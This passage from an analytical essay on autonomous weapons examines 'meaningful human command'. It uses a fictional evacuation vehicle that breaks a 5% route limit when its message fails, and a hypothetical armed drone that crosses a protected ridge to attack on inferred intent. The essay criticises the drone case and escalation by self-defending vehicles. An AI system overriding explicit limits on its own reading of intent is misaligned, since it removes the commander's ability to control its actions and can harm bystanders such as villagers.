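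The account leaves open how reliably a weapon must respond and whose reasons count. It also isn't a complete test of right and wrong, since on this view a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is to blame because of that control.

### Command by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that armed forces should aim for command instead of control, because continuous supervision slows decisions and the links it needs give an enemy more to attack. Under "meaningful human command", a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to do the job. They base this on how many Western armies already treat junior officers.

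Their illustration is a fictional ground vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier:

1. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and asks for concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.
2. The dry track throws up dust that could give the vehicle away, so it slows down. This adds 2–3%, which is within the limit.
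3. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message fails.
4. The vehicle takes the detour without waiting, because the commander's intent was to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay.
5. The message gets through when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves the detour.

On a one-hour journey, the limit would be three minutes and the detour just over four. Carrying on was sensible, since waiting for permission could have killed the soldier. But the order didn't cover a failed message, so the software had to rely on its own interpretation of what the commander wanted.

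Now suppose the vehicle is an armed drone with orders to destroy the tanks in a valley and to ask before attacking anything beyond the eastern ridge. The link fails, and a tank drives over the ridge towards a village. By the same reasoning, the drone should follow and attack, because the commander wanted the tanks destroyed, nobody can answer its request, and waiting would let the tank escape.

That would be a terrible result. Breaking the 5% limit for the wounded soldier's sake made sense because the limit served him, but the limit at the ridge protects villagers who gain nothing from the mission. A commander can also approve a detour halfway through, or order the vehicle back, but approving an attack after the explosion changes nothing. The American directive instead requires a weapon to stop when it reaches its limits and can't request further instructions.

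The reasoning applies to an armed vehicle's movements but not to its use of force. A vehicle that has lost its link could reasonably take a longer route home than its orders allowed, or wait behind a different hill, but it should never relax the limits on what it may attack. Hepworth and colleagues intend their idea for all military AI, including autonomous weapons, so commanders who adopt it would need to specify which limits a vehicle may relax.

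They also reject the responsibility gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. This identifies the people who sent the vehicle, but the tracing condition also requires someone in that chain to have understood beforehand that the vehicle would treat the 5% limit as optional.

### Vehicles that fire back

Even with limits on attack, an armed vehicle may start a fight by defending itself. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists escalation as a strategic concern about these weapons, and failures that cascade at machine speed as a military one. Software that fires whenever it detects an attack will sometimes mistake a harmless manoeuvre for one. If both sides use such software, one mistake can lead to an exchange of fire that nobody ordered, and people who have lost contact with their vehicles can't stop it.

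Rare mistakes add up across a fleet. Suppose that 20 armed patrol boats each have one close encounter with a foreign ship every day, and that the software wrongly detects an attack in one encounter in 1,000. Over 30 days, the chance that at least one boat opens fire by mistake is about 45%. If operators catch nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance falls to about 6%. If an opponent jams the whole fleet, operators can no longer catch mistakes and the chance returns to about 45%, which puts the opponent's own ships in danger. In the RAND wargame described earlier, the speed of autonomous systems also led to escalation that the players had not intended.

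The best reply is that a vehicle that never fires back invites attack. An opponent could sink or capture it at no risk, and might grow bolder each time. But people can still respond to the loss later, when they know more about what happened. President Trump had time to call off the strikes on Iran in 2019, and could do so more easily because nobody had been aboard the drone. If a vehicle fires back unsupervised, people lose the chance to wait and decide for themselves.

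Once two sides are at war, the main danger is that an unmanned vehicle hits a neutral ship or aircraft and draws another country in. Holding fire is also much harder to justify when a vehicle is escorting people, because the drivers in a convoy may die if it lets an attacker through.
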